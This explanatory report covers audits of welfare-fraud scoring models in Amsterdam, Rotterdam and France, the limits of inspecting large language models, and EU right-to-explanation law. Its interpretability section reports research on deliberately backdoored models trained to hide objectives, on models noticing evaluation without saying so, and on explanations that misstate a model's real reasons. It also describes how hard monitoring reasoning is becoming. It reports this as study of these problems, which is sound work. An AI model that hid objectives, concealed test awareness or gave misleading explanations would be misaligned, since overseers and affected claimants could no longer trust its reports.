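The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications worth investigating. The bias also reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, a difference of 3.3 percentage points. With 800 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 3.6 points, so the true gap could be zero. The city would have needed a longer pilot to be sure. Paul de Koning, who managed the project, wanted about 12 more months, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say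 the model wasn't discriminating.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, but Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city's own analysis had found their decisions biased too.

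*Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use. The entry still includes claims, written before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than staff do and is better at choosing cases. It does not mention that the pilot contradicted those claims.

### Why reading the model was not enough

An applicant could see from Amsterdam's charts how their assets or number of addresses had counted. But no chart covered gender or nationality, so the charts could not reveal a bias against women or Dutch nationals. To find such a bias, somebody had to compare the flags of real applicants across groups.

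Nobody could have predicted the reversal from the charts, either, since the city had seen balanced results for nationality from the reweighted model before it began the pilot. A model with the same curves can flag different groups when different people apply. Suppose that having many past addresses raises the score. If most applicants with many addresses are migrants one year and recently divorced Dutch people the next, the bias will change direction without any change to the model. Differences in how staff judged the flagged applications could have had the same effect. Lighthouse Reports could not establish what caused the reversal. It suggests that the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not why they fell on different groups.

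Rotterdam's model was far harder to read than Amsterdam's, yet the audit revealed more about how it worked than one would expect of a "black box". With the file and the records, the auditors could measure the effect of gender, separate it from the effects of related inputs and test combinations of traits, but they could not measure how often the model was wrong about each group. In Amsterdam, auditors could measure errors by group, but not for combinations such as migrant women. In both cases, the main gap in what auditors could learn came from missing data about people, not from the model's mathematics.

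A readable model would still have saved work in Rotterdam. If the city had used an explainable boosting machine, a chart of gender's effect on the score would have shown the penalty for women immediately, and residents could have objected before the city scored anyone.

The Amsterdam results also depend on the city's honesty. The auditors saw no sign that it had altered the totals, which largely agreed with its internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier report by more than rounding, though the overall findings were the same. The city said its own bias tests had not looked at whether applicants had children.

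### France's published model

The effects of publishing a model's code can be studied on a larger scale in France, where the national family benefits fund, CNAF, scores about 13.8 million households to choose which to check for overpayments. On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code of a new model it had begun using that month. It had previously refused to release the code of a model in use.

Readers can see the weight of each input directly in the published files. Each weight is expressed as an odds ratio, the number by which a trait multiplies the odds of a serious overpayment. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing by a digital rights group and 14 other organisations, lists many of them. The model has one part for months in which CNAF filled in claimants' income declarations for them and another for earlier months. For the earlier months, average benefits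 above €1,400 a month have an odds ratio of 1.9, while an income of twice the minimum wage has one of 0.5.

The weights alone don't show how the model treats single parents. CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018*, a table of the previous model's inputs, gives single-parent families an odds ratio of 1.7, compared with 1 for couples with children. CNAF left almost all the inputs that it thought could discriminate directly out of the new model. The new model's employment input puts 98% of single parents in a category with an odds ratio of 1, which doesn't change their score. Single parents were about 18% of the households in the old model's sample. Yet CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of an ethics meeting, reports that they make up 43% of the highest-scoring 5% of households under the old model, and 43% or 40% under the new one, depending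 on the part of the model.

Other inputs must therefore produce most of the difference. One candidate is whether a household could receive or pay child maintenance, which mostly concerns separated parents and has an odds ratio of 1.9. Single parents also have more long-lasting overpayments, 31% against an average of 18%, so not all of the difference is error. Their share of the households checked depends on how many checks CNAF makes. Its forecasts, which a reader could not get from the code, are about half if it checks only the top 1%, and 40% to 43% if it checks the top 5%.

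Since October 2024, the 15 organisations have been asking the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that ten more organisations joined the case in January and that France's ombudsperson had told the court that the system discriminates. CNAF argues that it needs the same inputs to calculate benefits. The organisations reply that using a fact to pay someone is different from using it to pick them for a check. CNAF also says that it can't avoid inputs linked to income, because many benefits depend on income, and that the only alternative is to choose households at random.

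The case was still pending when the organisations filed their observations on 30 January 2026. They asked the court, if it rejected their main arguments, at least to end the scoring as of 1 January, when the new model came into use. CNAF's ethics group had asked for the analysis of single parents to be repeated for nationality and disability, and for data on the checks that staff actually carry out with the new model.

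## How far large neural networks and language models can be inspected

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It reads a prompt, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An office can use one to summarise a claimant's file, draft a letter or recommend a decision. These models are opaque because of their scale, and most tools that work on risk models are hard to apply to them.

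### Prompts instead of columns

A risk model takes the same inputs for everyone, so an auditor can shuffle one column and measure the effect. Pretrained networks for tables also take fixed columns. A language model's prompt has none, and one claimant's letter may mention a late report three times while another's leaves it out. The auditor has to decide whether to vary words, sentences or facts, and the results depend on that choice. Shapley values also need a background population, and it is unclear what an average sentence would be. Trying every subset of 20 sentences takes about a million runs, and trying every subset of 500 words would take about 10¹⁵⁰.

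The output is text too, so the auditor has to turn it into a number, such as the share of runs in which the model recommends refusal. Many systems pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different recommendations.

Reading a large language model's weights by hand is hopeless. Qwen3-32B, an open model of moderate size, has about 32 billion parameters, the numbers learned during training. Reading one per second would take about 1,000 years, and the reader would find no weight specific to a topic such as late reporting, because the same parameters process every topic.

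### Altering the prompt

An auditor can still change a fact in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. It gives different answers although the patients' descriptions differ only in age, so age affected the result. When an office fills a standard prompt template from a form, the auditor can run this test on thousands of cases, much as the Rotterdam auditors changed everyone's gender.

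Free text needs more care, because changing a claimant's gender in a letter may mean changing a name, the pronouns and a mention of pregnancy, then checking that the letter still makes sense. The auditor also has to repeat each run. Suppose a model recommends refusal in 70 of 100 runs when a letter comes from a woman, and in 50 of 100 when the same letter comes from a man. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With ten runs of each letter, the margin would be about 42 points.

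Mayne and colleagues object to tests that change only one thing at a time, because such tests miss effects that depend on combinations. Automatic edits can also produce medically inconsistent records. They instead compare real records that differ in at most two facts. This works for tables turned into text, but few pairs of real letters are that similar.

These tests need only query access and measure the behaviour that matters to a claimant. Like all queries, they reveal only the effects that somebody thought to test.

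### Reading internal activity

An auditor who has the model file can also look at what happens between the prompt and the answer. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through dozens of layers. In each layer, thousands of neurons read the list. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and uses it to change the list. Leaving out the parts of the network that move information between tokens, the change is

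new list = old list + Σ a_i w_i

where a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_i is a fixed list of numbers that belongs to that neuron. Training sets w_i, while a_i varies with the text.

One old tool, the logit lens, converts the list of numbers from a middle layer into a prediction of the next token, as if the network had stopped there. Another, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rewrite that list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. People then try to work out what each feature means.

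A newer tool translates the activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study, one to describe a list of activations in words and the other to reconstruct the list from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The method revealed cases in which the model's activity indicated that it was being tested, although its answer didn't mention this.

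The method can also reveal traits of a user that the text only implies, such as gender or occupation. A benefits office that deletes gender from its prompts could use it to check whether the model infers gender anyway. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth or clarity, so a fluent description can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods, and anyone else using these descriptions should too.

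### Changing internal components

A network can contain information that does not affect its answer, as with a proxy that a risk model ignores. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers set a neuron's activation to zero and see whether the answer changes, or add a chosen list of numbers to the residual stream to push the model towards some behaviour. With enough such measurements, they can trace a circuit, the set of components that together produce an output.

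Researchers used to trace circuits mainly through learned features, because they assumed single neurons were too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe the computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, so the autoencoder may not be necessary.

However, researchers usually have to alter many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, according to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026). Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still interpret them. An auditor who wanted to remove a model's response to nationality would probably face the same difficulty as with Rotterdam's many language inputs.

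### How tangled the networks are

Whether anyone could extend such tracing to a whole network depends on how neatly the network separates concepts. For years, most researchers thought networks mixed them together. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of neuron activations. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, so the network could fit in the extra concepts with some interference between them. Each neuron would then help represent many unrelated concepts.

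Measurements from 2023 supported this view. In a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The essay treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata also argues that many poles that seem to mix different ideas actually respond to offshoots of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters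 "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the audits behind the 90% figure are preliminary. The figure also depends on what an auditor counts as one job and which activations they ignore as too weak. An auditor who counts "diy" and "do it yourself" as separate jobs will get a lower number from the same neuron.

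Shone and Dunlap measured what a neuron adds to the residual stream, rather than only what makes it respond. One neuron in a Llama model responds to text about a password-cracking tool and to text about the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's general view but doesn't confirm the 90% figure, because a neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without ever adding both at once.

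In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a network's activity matters to its predictions. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which contains blocks called experts, only some of which run for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those experts, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, so a description such as "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron also responded to Utah.

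The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai repeated the first test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. A person checking one neuron a second would need more than three days to go through a single token. The group hasn't yet tested the 90% claim, and nobody else appears to have done so independently.

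Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two camps in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, and thinks that networks compress concepts in the residual stream, where space is limited, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise.

Recent findings are strong evidence against the claim that single neurons are mostly meaningless, but much weaker support for the idea that people can understand a whole network. Even a model that people can read directly from charts becomes unreadable once it has a few hundred of them, and a language model has far more neurons than that. Programs can interpret some of the neurons, but someone has to check the programs.

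### Partial tools instead of complete accounts

Two leading laboratories no longer aim mainly for a complete account of how a model works, which has proved difficult to produce. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic had made a similar change, towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors based on translating internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

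Britain's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

A tool that gives only a partial view of a model can still answer a narrow question well. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a special purpose) with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had introduced. Neurons were less effective at detecting harmful text, where they beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An authority that commissions a fine-tuned model could ask for both versions so that its auditor can look for what changed.

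### Blind audits

Researchers test whether auditors can find an undisclosed fault by planting one in a model. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it had learned would earn reward from the automatic graders used in training, even where the graders were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the model had acquired it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. Because that team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

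A larger test gave less encouraging results for methods that rely on a model's internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which made 56 models, all based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The auditor, an AI agent, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

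| Tools added to ordinary chat | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automated tester with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |

Without the helper model, tools for prompting in unusual ways did no better than ordinary chat. Their value came from trying many different prompts. Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but made almost no difference on comparable models that learned the behaviour from example conversations.

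Some of the internal tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it might call a tool too rarely, mistake noise for a signal, or fail to draw the right conclusion. A skilled human team might do better with the same tools, and the tools are changing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that agents given the team's text descriptions outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to the model's training data.

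Even the best tool in the AuditBench test missed the planted behaviour in 42% of investigations, with ten guesses allowed. An authority shouldn't treat a clean result from an open-ended search as proof that a model has no hidden fault. But its auditors will often have the easier task of testing whether nationality changes a recommendation, which they can do directly by changing the nationality in real files.

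### Whether a model's stated reasons are true

Language models, unlike risk models, can explain their answers in words. But the explanation is also generated text, and nothing in how a model produces it guarantees a true account of the computation. Earlier tests looked for false explanations by using prompts designed to mislead the model or searching its reasoning for errors. Mayne and colleagues point out that stronger models pass these tests because they make fewer mistakes, so passing doesn't show that their explanations are true.

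They propose another test. If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Another language model, the predictor, sees a case and the first model's answer, then guesses the answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

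Mayne and colleagues tested whether models' explanations of their answers help predict the models' decisions. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, jobs and moral dilemmas, using five predictors. The explanations cut prediction errors by 11% to 37%. For comparison, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% cuts errors by about 33%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks. The conclusion also held for the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer.

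Stated reasons carry information, but most of the prediction errors remained. In about 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For the strongest models, the rate was around 7%. If that rate held for an office that sent out 10,000 explanations, about 700 would seriously mislead their readers.

One of these failures is especially relevant to public decisions. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. A preference for sparing women can explain both answers, but the stated principle can explain only the first. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

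That pattern doesn't seem to be typical. In the income-prediction task, misleading explanations were no more common when the two cases differed in sex, race or age, but about 1.4 times as common when they differed in education. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task, and are not mainly concealing social bias. These results are averages, so one person's explanation can still leave out the fact that decided their case.

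Written reasoning may also be getting less complete. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model's explanation could be true but leave out more of what the model does.

### Using a language model in a public office

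New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to help business owners follow local rules. According to Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, the chatbot often advised people to break the law, for example by telling employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. It ran on outside companies' models, and the city hadn't tested it enough on the questions it would face. Testing it on legal questions with known answers would have exposed the fault without any need to inspect the models' neurons.

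Rystrøm and colleagues argue that language models differ from ordinary black-box models mainly because much of the development work moves outside the authority. A benefits office that builds its own risk model controls the training and the past cases used in it. With a language model, an outside provider usually chooses the data and the design, so the authority's auditor may only be able to query the model and read documents about it. The authority may then be tempted to rely on the provider's general benchmarks or on the model's own explanations.

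An office might use a language model to recommend whether to grant a hardship payment. If the model recommends refusal and writes that the claimant supplied no recent payslip, an official can check whether one is in the file. The official can also add a recent payslip to a copy of the file and run the model several more times. If it still recommends refusal in most runs, the missing payslip wasn't the deciding reason. If the recommendation usually changes, the payslip mattered, though other facts may have too.

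This check takes minutes, but it tests only the reasons stated in the model's text. To look for unstated reasons, the office would have to vary names, nationalities and family details across many files, before launch and after each change of model or prompt. Neither test makes the model's text the official's own reasoning. An official who signs a persuasive draft without assessing the case may have no reasons beyond those in the draft.

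A safer design would limit the language model to a smaller task, such as extracting stated facts from a letter, like the date of a late report, and quoting the sentence that supports each one. An official would confirm the facts, and published rules or a directly readable model would then decide the claim. The language model could still misread a letter or overlook a fact, but the claimant could see which facts the office had used and correct any errors.

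Whichever design the office chooses, it needs a record of the full prompt, the model's version and settings, and the output. Without this record, an auditor can't reconstruct a particular case. The record isn't always enough, because a provider may withdraw the version the office used, and then nobody can test the case on it. An office that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the model file and let an auditor examine the model's internal activity.

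## The right to an explanation in European Union law

People in the EU can use two laws to find out why a public office or lender gave them a particular score. The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that a computer makes alone. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether it gave people a right to an explanation, until the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the question in 2025. The AI Act also covers decisions that staff make with a model's help, but its right to an explanation will probably have no practical effect before December 2027.

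### Two articles and a recital

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits office will normally need a law authorising such decisions, because it has no contract with claimants and they can hardly refuse consent freely. Where an exception applies, people must still be able to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

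Article 15(1)(h) lets people who face such a decision ask the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to use their data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information without being asked.

None of these articles mentions an explanation. Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create an obligation by itself.

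In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it would not. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. Under Articles 13 and 14, a controller may have to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" before it has decided anything, so the information can only be general. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words, and the three argued that they mean the same thing there. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

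A city could satisfy the narrower reading by sending every welfare recipient the same leaflet about its model, but the wider reading would require it to tell each person about their own case.

### When a score counts as a decision

All these rights depend on an automated decision, and an organisation that only calculates scores can say that it makes none. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ, the German credit agency SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

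In its SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU (2023) rejected this defence. Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. A credit agency's score is therefore an automated decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

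The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to reveal the logic it used, and the lender, which might have to, generally wouldn't know it.

Under the judgment, Article 22 is also a prohibition in principle, so an organisation, including a public body, can break it even if nobody complains. A national law that authorises automated decisions must include safeguards, among them measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. The CJEU left the German court to check whether Germany's law on using scores met these conditions.

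It's hard to say how far the ruling extends. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, stresses that it rests on a factual finding about how banks treated low scores. The CJEU did not specify what percentage of low-scoring applicants a lender must refuse for the ruling to apply. A lender that refuses 98% of them clearly resembles the banks in the case, but a court could rule either way on one that refuses 60%.

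Selecting people for checks raises a similar problem. Rotterdam's model ranked welfare recipients for investigation, and staff then decided whether they had broken the rules. If the ranking almost always determined who faced an investigation, which could include a home search, there is a good argument that the ranking was itself a decision with a significant effect. But SCHUFA doesn't settle this, because the judges were concerned about cases with three parties, and a city that both scores and investigates people has all the information itself.

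### A refused ten-euro phone contract

The next case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. In October 2019 the court ruled against the company. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at her score.

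That ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused because it thought the company had already disclosed enough. CK then took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court.

That court saw clear signs that the company's information was false. The score and other details the company had sent to CK indicated very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had led to the conclusion that she couldn't afford €10 a month. An explanation of the disclosed score would have been useless to her, because a different result had lost her the contract.

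The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to provide. The expert's minimum list was:

- the data about CK that the company had processed, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same number of points

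The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required the company to disclose this much.

### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The ruling settled the old dispute in favour of the wider reading. The judges' main argument, which was close to Selbst and Powles's, was that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

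The person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in obtaining the result. The judges arrived at this phrase partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The English text uses "logic", while the Czech uses a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible.

A controller fails that test if it only hands over a complex mathematical formula or describes every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A complete account of one person's score from Rotterdam's 500 decision trees would list the answers to thousands of questions. An auditor could use such a list, but the person scored would learn almost nothing from it. The judges ruled only that the formula is not a sufficient explanation by itself, so a controller may still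 include it with something clearer.

The complexity of a calculation also doesn't excuse a controller from its duty to enable people to understand which of their data it used and how. The CJEU refers to official guidelines under which controllers should find simple ways to explain the rationale for a decision or the criteria they relied on.

The judges said, for example, that for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which might say that the operator would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

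The CJEU offered this example as one possibility among others and left the decision to the national court, so it did not approve such statements in general. The words "transparent and intelligible" also describe the form of an explanation more than its content. The judgment separately requires that CK be able to understand which data the company used. A sentence about her address would be easy to understand, but it wouldn't tell her that the company had also used her age and sex. On the safer reading, a controller can use a variation to explain the result but must also say which data it used.

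The word "actually" also meant that if the profiling used to refuse CK a contract differed from the version she received, she was entitled to the real profile and to an explanation of why the two results differed. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list or give her a right to other people's scores so she could test the explanation herself. She can check her own data for errors under the general right of access in Article 15. To find out whether the company has described its method truthfully, she will usually need a court or a data protection authority, which can demand the underlying information.

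### Trade secrets and fraud prevention

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case and a country can't decide the result in advance. A controller that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data.

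This makes secrecy much less useful as a defence. Previously, a company could assert that its weights were a trade secret and leave the customer to prove otherwise without having seen them. Now someone independent can examine them. The customer may still receive only part of the information, but a controller can't refuse to disclose anything at all on the grounds of secrecy.

A benefits office is more likely to argue that an explanation would help fraudsters. Article 23 of the GDPR allows governments to restrict the right to an explanation for purposes that include preventing crime and protecting social security, but only through legislation. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of fundamental rights. Where relevant, the law must also specify which data it covers, how far the restriction goes and what safeguards prevent abuse. An office that refuses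 to explain a score to prevent fraud should therefore be able to name the law that permits the refusal.

### Opacity as a reason not to use a system

In CK's case, the controller had to explain its system however complicated it was. In an earlier case, *Ligue des droits humains*, the CJEU treated opacity as a reason not to use certain systems at all. A Belgian human rights group of that name had challenged Belgium's law on air passenger data, which implemented an EU directive. Airlines send booking records to a national unit, which searches them for signs of terrorism or serious crime, partly by comparing passengers with "pre-determined" criteria. Staff must review every match individually before anyone acts on it.

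In June 2022 the judges held that these criteria rule out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, because criteria that a program can rewrite are not set in advance. They added that such technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger. Staff then couldn't review the match properly, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy in court, particularly the chance to argue that the result was discriminatory. Review was needed because at least five out of six people whom the automated searches flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been wrongly matched.

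The first reason doesn't apply to most models used in public offices. Rotterdam's model, for example, changed only when people retrained it each year. The second reason would apply to it, because an official can find it just as hard to explain why a fixed set of 500 trees flagged someone. But the judges were interpreting one directive about a very intrusive form of surveillance, and it isn't clear that they would extend their reasoning to a welfare check.

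The two judgments are easier to reconcile than they appear. In CK's case, the judges assumed that the company could explain its scoring but was unwilling to. A controller that really can't explain a result still owes the explanation, so it can't lawfully use that model for fully automated decisions. This is an inference from the 2025 judgment that the CJEU has not stated, but it leads to much the same result as the passenger case.

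Under the passenger judgment, authorities need not reveal the criteria during the administrative stage, but they must enable the person to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that the person can decide whether to sue. If the case reaches court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs applied them. The person must be able to do the same, except where state security is at stake. An office worried about fraud could adopt a similar arrangement, if the legislation allowed it.

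### Proposed changes to Article 22

The CJEU doesn't appear to have qualified the 2025 ruling since, but legislators may change the article it depends on. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* follows a bill that the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Under the Commission's text, Article 22 would list the situations in which an organisation may take fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. An organisation could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

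EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the bill for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change would most affect lenders and phone companies, which rely on the contract exception. A benefits office would still need a law to authorise its decisions.

Member state governments seem less keen on the change. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the governments' first compromise text appeared to drop the new structure for Article 22. They agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now negotiate with the Parliament. Until the two sides adopt a final text, the existing Article 22 applies.

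### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR's explicit right to information about a model's logic applies to solely automated decisions. The more seriously an official considers a case, the less likely the decision is to count as solely automated, and the weaker the claimant's right to learn how the model worked. The claimant can still ask for a copy of their data, which should include the score, but may not get an explanation of the score.

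Article 86 of the AI Act addresses this gap. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so the right to an explanation still applies when a person makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

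| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated ones, including scores on which others draw strongly | Those based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, even if a human decides |
| Who must explain | The controller | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The role of the system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
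| Main limits | Rights of others; restrictions in legislation | Critical infrastructure; exceptions in EU or national law; cases where EU law already gives the same right |

The AI Act's right covers more decisions but may require less detail. An office could say that a model had placed a claim among the riskiest 5%, that an official had then found undeclared income, and that the claim was refused because of that income. This arguably describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the claimant would not learn what had raised the score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The CJEU reasoned the same way about the GDPR and might do so for Article 86, although the article doesn't contain that test.

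Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so people facing fully automated decisions will normally use the GDPR. Before the Act was adopted, an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned how much the new article adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, though its author still expected the article to be useful. Since the CJEU's ruling, the article adds to the GDPR mainly for decisions in which a human has real influence.

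Whether a model counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes credit scoring, with an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. A model that only picks which claims to check might fall outside the wording about benefits, although a benefits office would struggle to argue this if the checks regularly led to cuts. Models that select taxpayers for audits don't seem to be on the list.

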